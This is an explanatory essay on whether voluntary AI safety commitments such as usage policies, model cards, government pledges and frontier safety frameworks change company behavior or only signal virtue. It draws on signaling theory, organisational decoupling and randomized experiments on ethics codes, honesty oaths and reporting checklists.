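# Do Cheaply Adopted AI Safety Commitments Change Behavior or Only Signal Virtue?

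## What safety commitments are and what makes them cheap

An AI safety commitment is a rule or promise that an AI company or a group of researchers adopts without being legally required to. Some commitments cover the adopter's own conduct, such as testing a model before release, and others cover what customers may do with the model. Most are cheap to adopt because a company only has to draft a page or two, have a lawyer read it, and post it online or send an executive to a signing ceremony. People disagree about the value of such an easy promise because it might change how its adopters behave or only make them look careful, and the document looks the same in both cases.

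### Four instruments

An acceptable use policy sets out what users may not do with a developer's model. Developers make it binding through their terms of service or the model's licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers and counts 127 different prohibited uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 12, covers anyone who submits a request to the company's Claude models, including through another firm's product. It prohibits weapons design, breaking into computer systems and tracking people without their consent, among other things. An Anthropic team monitors use and can warn, suspend or cut off violators. Business customers probably read such policies most closely. Klyman thinks the policies may restrain companies, which worry about legal risk, but doubts that they have much effect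 on the average individual user.

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, giving its intended uses, test results and limitations. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed one to two pages under nine headings and wrote two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. They hoped the readers would include engineers choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model's errors, who might use the card to seek a remedy. A card is advice, not a contract, so someone who uses a model for a purpose its card lists as out of scope breaks no agreement. Companies now publish much longer versions for their most capable models, usually called "system cards".

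A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight such promises to the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists security testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reporting of models' abilities and limits.

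A frontier safety framework is a voluntary commitment in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes one example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology, "High" means the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

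The last instrument, the ethics checklist, is a set of questions that a team or an author must answer during a project. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has asked authors since 2021 to complete one with each paper. Some questions concern the work's limitations and its possible harms to society, and authors can answer yes, no or not applicable. The conference adopts the checklist, but the authors fill it in and the reviewers read it.

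The main dates are few:

- January 2019: Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards at a conference in Atlanta, having posted their paper the previous October.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).
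- May 2024: Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signers by the following February.
- September 2026: Six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.

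Mitchell and colleagues wrote mainly for people who build, choose or are affected by models, but the later promises were made to governments, which could press for laws instead.

### Adoption cost and keeping cost

A commitment's adoption cost is what it takes to make the commitment, mostly the time to write and publish it, and its keeping cost is what it takes to honor it.

| Instrument | Adoption cost | Keeping cost |
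|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Drafting rules, or reusing another developer's licence | Monitoring use, closing accounts, turning customers away |
| Model card | Filling in a short template | Testing the model on many groups of people and publishing the bad results |
| Voluntary commitment | Signing and announcing | Paying for security and outside tests, delaying or cancelling a release |
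| Ethics checklist | Adding a form to a process | Changing or dropping a project when the honest answer is bad |

Software has made the items in the middle column even easier to adopt. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, lists two tools for producing them: the model-sharing site Hugging Face's web application for writing a card from scratch, and the US Census Bureau's card generator. Licences spread in the same way. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carry Meta's Llama 2 licence, and with it Meta's acceptable use policy, though many are presumably adaptations of Llama 2 itself.

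Adopting a policy can even benefit the developer. Meta's licence makes users responsible for claims arising from their use of the model, and Klyman found that 16 of the 30 developers forbid customers to build a competing service. A company that cared nothing about safety would still want those clauses. But a developer with a policy may also lose business, because a cautious client's lawyers may steer it toward a model with no restrictions. Klyman suggests this is one reason some developers have no policy.

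The length of a policy is a poor guide to how burdensome it is to keep. Developers who let anyone download their models ban 24.5 uses on average, against 20 for developers who keep their models on their own servers. One of Klyman's explanations is that the first group often cannot enforce its rules against individual users, so another ban adds little burden. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and Klyman offers other explanations too, such as standard licences that come with long lists of bans. Even if those explain the gap, a ban that nobody can enforce places almost no burden on the developer that adopts it.

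Some commitments cost a company nothing to keep unless a particular condition is met. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, the signers promise, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Few promises could cost more for a company whose business is releasing models, but this one cost nothing on the day of signing because no signer was announcing that it had reached the extreme case. Similarly, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, so they applied to no product then on sale.

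Suppose a company expects a 5% chance that its promise will force it to hold back a model within two years, and that the delay would cost it $2 billion. If it intends to keep its word, it takes on an expected cost of $100 million when it signs. If it doesn't, it pays only for the press release and risks its reputation if anyone notices the breach. When the company signs, outsiders can't tell which it intends.

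### From adoption to less misuse

Several things have to happen before a commitment protects anybody. Take a promise to test whether AI models can help with biological weapons. A company has to adopt the promise, then implement it by hiring testers and running the tests before each release. A bad result then has to change a decision, so that the company delays the model or adds a filter. Finally, the delay or filter has to mean that fewer people get dangerous help, which won't happen if they can use a rival's model instead.

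Companies can fail at any step between making a commitment and carrying it out. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Companies can miss even a commitment to publish a document. The Seoul signers were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, but only ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's list of companies that had done so by December 2025.

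A company may also implement a commitment without changing its decisions. Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere's has neither. If a framework has no such condition, the company can run its tests, get an alarming result and release the model without breaking a promise to stop.

The last link is the hardest to observe. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this. Finding these operations is evidence that Anthropic looks for violations, which some developers cannot do. It does not show how many operators the ban deterred, or how many switched to another model after losing access.

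A study of one link therefore does not establish the next. Wang and colleagues used companies' own public documents to score them on the White House commitments (the average was 53%). Those documents are evidence about implementation, so a company could score 100% without changing any release decision. Losses also multiply along the chain. If 80% of adopters implemented a promise, half of those changed a decision because of it, and half of those changes reduced misuse, only one in five adoptions would have reduced misuse.

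### Selection and treatment

Even where adopters do behave better than other companies, the commitment may not be the reason. Gym membership has the same problem. Suppose that gym members exercise for four hours a week on average and other people for one. The gym cannot take credit for the whole three-hour gap, because people who like exercise are the ones who join. If the members would have managed three hours without the gym, then two hours of the gap existed before anyone signed up. Those two hours are a selection effect, a difference between adopters and non-adopters that precedes adoption. The remaining hour is the treatment effect, the change that joining caused:

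observed gap (3 hours) = selection effect (2 hours) + treatment effect (1 hour)

Nobody sees the three hours a member would have exercised without the gym. A researcher could hand out free memberships by lottery, so that winners and losers start out alike on average. Without a lottery, the researcher could follow the same people before and after they join, but many join in January, after resolving to exercise more anyway.

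Wang and colleagues found that companies which signed the White House commitments earlier tended to score higher, and that the six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Careful companies may sign first, signing may make companies more careful, or large companies may just have more staff to write public documents. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because no government has randomly assigned AI companies to sign a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers publish follow-up reports, partly to make clear whether they did anything they wouldn't have done without the commitment.

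### Four possible answers

There are four answers to test against the evidence, and the right one may differ between instruments and between companies.

A commitment may be an empty signal, in which case adopters' reputations improve but they behave no better than they did before, and no better than non-adopters. Companies have reason to reassure the public. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended nine days before the White House accord, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

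A commitment may instead be a reliable sign that a company was already careful. Adopters would then behave better than non-adopters by about the same margin before and after adoption. This pure selection effect would still help customers and regulators who cannot inspect a company from inside. The sign is reliable only if something keeps careless companies from adopting too, and formal models of signaling describe what that might be.

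If safety commitments change behavior, companies that adopt them should make some decisions that go against their short-term interest and that they would not otherwise have made. For example, a company might fund a safety team because it has publicly promised to run tests, or an employee might stop a launch by citing the commitment.

Commitments could also make things worse by replacing stronger rules. This could happen even if every signer improved a little, if the commitments kept a stronger law from passing. The 2023 commitments were officially meant to last only until regulation on the same subjects came into force. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". Basu writes that the 2026 accord made industry self-regulation the US government's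 formal response to a series of safety failures, with only a vague reference to future laws.

In California, by contrast, developers first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then made them mandatory. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. It is hard to know whether Washington or London would have legislated sooner without the pledges.

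## What theory predicts about promises that cost nothing to make

Long before AI companies made safety pledges, economists studied when to believe a claim that the speaker has reason to exaggerate, and sociologists studied why organisations adopt policies that their staff don't follow. Very little of this work concerns AI, but it gives fairly definite predictions about commitments that are easy to make.

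### Signals that separate careful firms from careless ones

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see how much education applicants have but can't tell how productive they are until some time after hiring them. In Spence's example, education adds nothing to productivity, but it can still reveal who is productive because productive people find it easier to acquire.

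Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education nets 2 − *y*, which is worse than the basic wage of 1 if *y* is above 1. A more productive applicant nets 2 − *y*/2, which is better than the basic wage if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups. At 1.5 units, the more productive applicants net 1.25 by studying, while the others would net 0.5 and so take the basic wage instead.

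The result depends on the signal costing less for people with the quality the employer wants. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same decision and the employer would learn nothing. Even a cost difference isn't always enough. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would cost too little to deter less productive workers, and three would cost too much for anyone.

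Signing a pledge fails Spence's condition because it costs careful and careless companies the same, almost nothing. Keeping the pledge costs careful companies less. A company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, for example, spends little extra to honor a promise to test them. But a company bears this cost only if it keeps its promise, so the difference helps outsiders identify careful companies only if they can see which ones did.

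Reputation might make a promise credible even if it cost nothing to make. Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of education is what makes their signals credible. AI companies go back to the same customers and governments with every new model, so they have more to lose from breaking a promise.

Spence also describes a market in which everybody acquires the same credential, so the employer learns nothing from it. With equal numbers in the two groups, the employer pays 1.5, the average, to anyone with the credential and 1 to anyone without it, whom it assumes to be less productive. If the credential takes 0.4 units of education, both groups find it worth getting. A pledge that every large AI company has signed could work the same way, so that observers learn little about a company from its signature but think worse of one that refuses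 to sign.

### When a costless message can inform

Costless talk can inform people if the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, an applicant to a firm with one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, the firm can learn how able she is by asking her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, the firm learns nothing from her answer.

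Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an informed speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can send useful messages, though only vague ones, and that the messages can be more informative when their interests are closer. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare solves a simple version with an adviser and a decision maker, which also applies to a company and a regulator.

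Suppose a model's safety is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows it. The regulator decides how freely the company may release the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants that number to match the model's safety. The company always wants a number 0.1 higher. It can't credibly report the exact safety number, because if the regulator believed it, the company would add 0.1 every time. But it can credibly sort its models into two grades, "risky" below some cutoff *c* and "safe" above it.

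A regulator who hears "risky" grants the average of the lower range, *c*/2, and one who hears "safe" grants the average of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. For a model exactly at the cutoff, the company must be indifferent between the two grades, so the freedom it wants, *c* + 0.1, has to lie midway between the two grants:

*c* + 0.1 = *c*/2 + 1/4, so *c* = 0.3

The company then calls 70% of its models safe. The regulator knows this, and grants 0.65 to those models and 0.15 to the rest. In general, the cutoff is 1/2 minus twice the company's bias, so it reaches zero at a bias of 1/4. At that bias or above, the regulator learns nothing from the company's messages. Even when the bias is small, there is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the company and the company says whatever it likes. Farrell and Rabin find that equilibrium implausible for people who share a language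 and have reason to listen.

Costless messages seem to sort people in real markets. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Buyers read a round price as a sign that the seller will bargain. Sellers in a hurry accept the lower offers for a faster sale, and patient sellers avoid round numbers.

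Safety pledges lack this kind of trade-off. Careful and careless companies both want customers and governments to believe they are careful, much as Sally wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability. A pledge would help tell them apart only if a reputation for care also brought something that careless companies dislike, such as customers who ask to see test results.

### A free promise with some chance of detection

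Most pledges fall between pure talk and a costly signal such as a university degree, because somebody may notice a breach. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models communication in which some messages cost nothing and others are costly to falsify. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on whether a breach is detected.

Suppose a firm can make a promise for free and gains 6 if it is believed. Keeping the promise costs a careful firm 2 and a careless firm 10. If a firm breaks its promise, outsiders detect the breach with probability *q*, and detection costs the firm 20, so the expected penalty is 20*q*.

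| Choice | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and keep | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Promise and break | 6 − 20*q* | 6 − 20*q* |
| No promise | 0 | 0 |

The careful firm always promises, since it can guarantee itself 4 by keeping the promise. It keeps the promise when 4 is more than 6 − 20*q*, which means *q* is above 0.1. The careless firm never keeps a promise, because keeping one would leave it worse off than not promising. It promises anyway when 6 − 20*q* is above zero, which means *q* is below 0.3.

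- **Below 0.1**, both firms promise and neither keeps the promise. At *q* = 0.05, breaking it yields 5.
- **Between 0.1 and 0.3**, both firms promise and only the careful firm keeps the promise. At *q* = 0.2, breaking it yields 2, which is less than the careful firm's 4 but more than the careless firm would get by staying silent.
- **Above 0.3**, the careless firm does not promise. At *q* = 0.4, breaking the promise would leave it with −2.

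In the middle range, the pledge changes behavior but doesn't work as a signal. The careful firm spends 2 on safety that it would not have spent otherwise, but nobody can identify it from the list of signers. So a pledge may have changed behavior even if obviously careless companies signed it.

Which firms change their behavior depends on how much the promise costs to keep. If keeping it cost the careless firm 5 instead of 10, then above *q* = 0.25 the firm would promise and keep its word, because a sure gain of 1 would be better than breaking its word and risking getting caught. A promise that is moderately expensive to keep can therefore make careless firms behave better, but one that is very expensive to keep can only deter them from promising.

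The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, so *q* is close to 1 for a promise to publish. Yet several of the Seoul signers missed their deadline for publishing a framework. Their penalty was probably far below the 20 in the example. With a penalty of 1, both firms would break their promises even if detection were certain.

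Holding the value of being believed at 6 is a simplification, because audiences learn. Customers who had seen every firm break its promises would pay nothing for a new one. If customers saw half the signers break their promises and valued a promise at 3 instead of 6, the careless firm would drop out at 0.15. The careful firm would still keep its promise above 0.1, because that threshold depends only on the penalty and what it costs the firm to keep the promise.

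### Policies that drift away from practice

The example treats *q* as fixed, but companies have some control over how closely anyone looks. It also assumes that a firm that breaks a promise has decided to. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe how daily practice can differ from policy without anyone deciding to deceive.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt offices, programs and procedures largely because laws, professions and public opinion treat these as proper. Adoption brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. But because the procedures are general, following them to the letter in a particular case would often be costly or make little sense. Close checking would only create a public record of how poorly the procedures fit the work. The organisation therefore keeps the policy, lets staff do the work informally, and avoids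 measuring how far practice departs from policy. Signs of this "decoupling" include vague goals, delegation to professionals, and records of activity in place of results. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

Regulators and customers help to keep this going because they often prefer not to inspect. An inspection would suggest that they doubt the organisation's competence or good faith.

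Decoupling should be weaker where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast car makers, whose cars customers and governments can inspect, with schools, whose graduates are much harder to discredit. AI safety looks more like schooling. A customer can soon tell whether a model writes working code, but not whether the developer properly tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly objects that under the White House and Seoul commitments, the companies define safety, evaluate themselves and interpret the results. This is a criticism of the commitments' design, and a company could still be keeping them.

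Meyer and Rowan think a show of good faith may be the best way for such organisations to get real effort from their staff, because staff who support the official policy in public also commit themselves "to making things work out backstage".

### How a free promise could still change behavior

A public promise helps staff who want the company to keep it. If an engineer asks for two more weeks of testing and the company has publicly promised the tests, a manager who refuses must explain why the company should break its word. Suppose that such a dispute lowers the firm's payoff by 1 through delays and resignations, even if outsiders never hear of it. Breaking the promise then yields 5 − 20*q*, and the careful firm keeps its word once *q* exceeds 0.05 instead of 0.1.

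A specific promise also raises *q*, because it gives outsiders a standard to check. Journalists can find out whether a company published test results before a release, but not whether it "takes safety seriously". In the example, raising *q* from 0.05 to 0.2 would lead the careful firm to keep its promise instead of breaking it, but would not change the careless firm's behavior.

Public promises may also help rivals to coordinate. A company might be willing to delay a release for safety tests if it expected its competitor to do the same. Farrell and Rabin analyse two games that fit this situation, one about hunters and one a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Their payoffs, applied to two AI companies, are:

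| Outcome | Hunters' game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 9 each | 7 each |
| Both release early | 7 each | 6 each |
| One releases early, the other waits | 8 and 0 | 8 and 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so in theory a promise to wait has no effect. In the stag hunt, a company that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too (it gets 9, compared with 8 for releasing early), so once the rival believes its promise to wait, the company has a reason to keep it.

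Farrell and Rabin credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the argument that the promise still isn't credible. A company that planned to release early would make the same promise, because it would get 8 instead of 7 if its rival waited. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would help a good deal anyway. They note that in experiments people often play even the prisoner's dilemma as if they wanted to cooperate with a cooperative partner.

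How much pledges can help AI companies coordinate therefore depends on whether a company would prefer to wait if it knew that its rivals would. Even then, coordination may be incomplete. Farrell (1987) modelled firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that cheap talk sometimes helped them avoid clashes but could not fully coordinate them if their interests conflicted even slightly.

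### How a free promise could make things worse

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to behave worse afterwards. A team that has just completed an ethics checklist might feel it has dealt with ethics and examine the next problem less carefully. Adopting the checklist would then lower standards, most likely in matters it doesn't cover. The idea is about individuals, and it is less clear that it would apply to a company, where the people who sign a pledge are rarely the ones who run the tests.

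Promises that are easy to make could also do harm by displacing regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models firms that cut pollution voluntarily to forestall a law. The firms first choose how much to cut. Consumers see this and decide whether to bear the cost of organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If the firms have cut enough, the further gain from a law is too small to justify that cost.

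Firms forestall a strict law by offering voluntary restraint only when organising for the law is neither too hard nor too easy. In an invented example, the law would be worth $10 million to the public and fighting for it would cost $4 million, leaving a gain of $6 million. If firms offer restraint worth $7 million to the public, the public does better to accept it, and the firms escape the stricter law. If the fight would cost $12 million, the public will never start it, and the firms need not offer anything. If it would cost almost nothing, the firms would have to offer nearly as much as the law would demand, so they have little reason to make an offer.

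Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this effect in data on 17 toxic chemicals released by American factories. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate these chemicals at the time, and releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers use membership as an indirect measure of the threat of regulation, and their statistical method is meant to allow for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership.

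They find that, under certain conditions, self-regulation of this kind leaves both firms and consumers better off. But they assume the voluntary step is binding, for instance because the firm has built it into its production technology. A promise alone isn't binding. If the public gives up the fight in return for a promise worth 7 and the firms then break it, the public ends up with nothing instead of 6. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally.

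People seem willing to settle for modest efforts. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict regulation when they learned of relatively modest voluntary environmental programs, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary programs weaken the demand for laws, but they don't show that a law failed to pass as a result.

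The evidence on AI is indirect and mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), using a 2023 survey, finds that people who trust AI companies more are less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI development. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, finds no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. The surveys asked different questions, and someone can favor regulation in general while opposing a slowdown. Neither result shows how a pledge affects trust.

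Not every pledge displaces a law. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition has already ruled out stronger measures, and observes that such agreements often appear where there is no strong threat of regulation. In those cases the public loses little from even a feeble pledge, because no law was coming.

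A pledge could also delay regulation. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a firm, activists and a regulator, and find that the firm restrains itself to preempt public rules. The published version concludes that allowing self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A pledge that postponed an AI law by two years could matter a great deal because AI models change so much in that time.

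### What the data should show

These accounts make different predictions about who signs, when they sign and what changes afterwards.

| Account | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Separating signal | Careful companies sign and careless ones stay out; signers already behaved better before signing |
| Empty talk | Companies of every kind sign; signing predicts nothing about conduct |
| Chance of detection | The same company keeps the promises that outsiders can check and neglects the others |
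| Decoupling | Policies, committees and reports multiply, but budgets and release decisions stay the same; companies resist outside evaluation |
| Help for staff and outside critics | Conduct improves after adoption, most of all where the promise is specific |
| Coordination of rivals | Companies keep costly promises while rivals keep theirs, and stop soon after a rival stops |
| Moral licensing | Conduct gets worse after adoption, mainly in areas that the commitment doesn't cover |
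| Forestalling law | Pledges cluster when legislation looks likely and weaken when the threat recedes |

Comparing signers with non-signers at a single moment can't separate the selection effect in the first row from the treatment effect in the fifth. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, found the same problem in education. A market where schooling only reveals ability can produce the same figures for education, salaries and productivity as one where schooling creates ability.

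## Experiments on ethics codes, oaths and checklists

Researchers have randomly assigned ethics codes, oaths and checklists to software developers, online volunteers and scientists. Random assignment separates the effect of a commitment from differences between those who choose to make it and those who don't. Nobody has randomly assigned safety pledges to AI companies. Researchers have also compared surgical teams before and after they adopted a checklist, which is weaker evidence.

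### A code of ethics for software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it works as one. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations, most of them taken from questions on a programmers' forum. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

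All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each situation, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. In one, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at work. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have taken the data home, compared with six of the 56 who did not. In the Volkswagen situation, 21 professionals in each group would have written the test-evading software (43% of those who saw the code and 38% of those who didn't). Web activity showed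 that nearly all the students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page introducing the company. Excluding the two students who did neither did not change the result.

But the sample was small. By the usual formula, a study with two groups of about 50 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 27 percentage points. Few documents would change people's behavior that much. The best oath in the tax experiment described below cut the share of dishonest participants by 13 points, and a study with this many professionals would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results. Their experiment is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a modest one.

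The choices were also hypothetical, so participants faced no pressure from a manager and no risk to their jobs. Real pressure could make a code matter less, because refusing would have consequences, or more, because a developer could cite the code as a reason to refuse. The experiment also compared the code with a general statement about ethics, so it measured only what the code adds to such a statement. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two, including the one whose method they followed, that found no significant effect.

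Students who recognised the real scandal did answer differently. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned Volkswagen, and none of them had been willing to write the software. Of the other 44 students, 12 had been willing, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may choose better if they see how their decisions resemble notorious ones. But awareness of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may have been more scrupulous to begin with. They may also have remembered that Volkswagen was caught and had to pay some $30 billion, in which case they had learned about detection and penalties as much as about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for professionals.

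### Oaths in a tax game

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with real money at stake, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play a tax game online. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, reported their own income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without penalty. Most participants first took one of 21 honesty oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected, while 953 took none.

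Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, the share of income that people declared, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Average compliance was 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% across all the oath groups, according to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*. These gains look small partly because most people were honest even without an oath. The share of participants who cheated to some degree was 31.3% without an oath and 18.5% with the best one.

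The baseline oath was "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", and the others changed or extended it.

| What the wording did | Example | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Named the exact act | "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | Largest gain, 8.5 points |
| Stated the rule | "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | Second largest |
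| Ruled out half-honesty | "either the reporting is honest or it is not" | Modest gain |
| Appealed to a social norm | Most people agree that honest reporting is right | Modest gain |
| Appealed to social bonds | "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | No significant effect |
| Appealed to self-image | "I am an honest person" | No significant effect |

People can misreport slightly and still think of themselves as honest. An oath that names the exact act probably worked best because it makes this harder. Many corporate pledges are more like the oaths in the last two rows, with promises to be responsible or to earn the public's trust. The researchers who study honesty could not predict which oaths would work best, although they did better than laypeople. A company that drafts a pledge by intuition will probably do no better than those researchers.

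How people took the oath mattered less than its wording. *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, published in IESE Insight by one of the researchers' business schools, reports that having people retype the oath instead of ticking a box made two of the oaths more effective, including the best one. The oath also seemed to work better just before the income report than before the sorting task, but that difference was not statistically significant.

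The result fits poorly with the simplest model of cheap talk. In the earlier example of a firm that makes a free promise, the firm always breaks its word if nobody can detect the breach. In the tax game, nobody punished lying, yet an oath still made some people more honest, so breaking their word must have made them think less of themselves.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, future managers sent messages to another player and could gain by lying. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when they had the chance to sign a truth-telling oath, though the evidence for this overall fall is weak (*p* = .07 on a one-sided test). The oath reduced lies that hurt the other player much more than lies that benefited both. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports several studies in which promising to tell the truth reduced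 cheating, but a commitment to another individual did not.

The stakes in the tax game were tiny. Participants withheld about $930 in all, or 14% of the tax due, which implies an average tax bill of roughly 30 cents. An oath that reduces cheating at that level may not do so when $30,000 is at stake. Shaul Shalvi, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that researchers still need to test how robust the effects are in the field and in other cultures.

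### Checklists for scientists

Complying with a checklist can take dozens of separate tasks, rather than the one honest act an oath requires. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the scientists assigned animals to groups and housed them. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but few papers follow them. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking authors to complete a checklist would improve compliance.

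The trial took place at PLOS ONE, a large online journal, in 2015. A computer randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. The journal handled 844 as usual. For the other 845, it asked authors to submit a checklist giving the page where the manuscript dealt with each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. The journal accepted 340 papers from the first group and 332 from the second, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group each came from.

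No paper in either group complied with all 38 items. The median paper complied with 36.8% of the relevant items in the usual group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Compliance improved significantly on only one item, the description of how the animals were kept (light cycle, food, water and so on), which 52.1% of papers met in the usual group and 74.1% in the checklist group. Authors know these details and can add them in a sentence, but they can't add a sample-size calculation they never made.

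PLOS ONE's staff never compared a completed checklist with the paper it described. If a checklist was missing, they sent one reminder and then let the manuscript proceed without it. Authors still returned a checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers (more than 90%), but none of those 301 papers reported every item in the guidelines. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts this pattern of formal compliance and largely unchanged practice.

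The checklist may have helped slightly. Reporting was better in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items and worse on six, mostly by a few percentage points. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large gains, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single item, because they thought smaller ones would not justify the extra work. The request also kept the median manuscript in the editorial office for nine days instead of six.

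Another trial had a similar result. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes an experiment at more than 40 journals that already endorsed CONSORT, a guideline for reporting clinical trials. Overall, authors who received a checklist tailored to their own trial reported it no more completely than the control group did. The researchers suspect the list was too long, and note that it did not explain how to satisfy each item.

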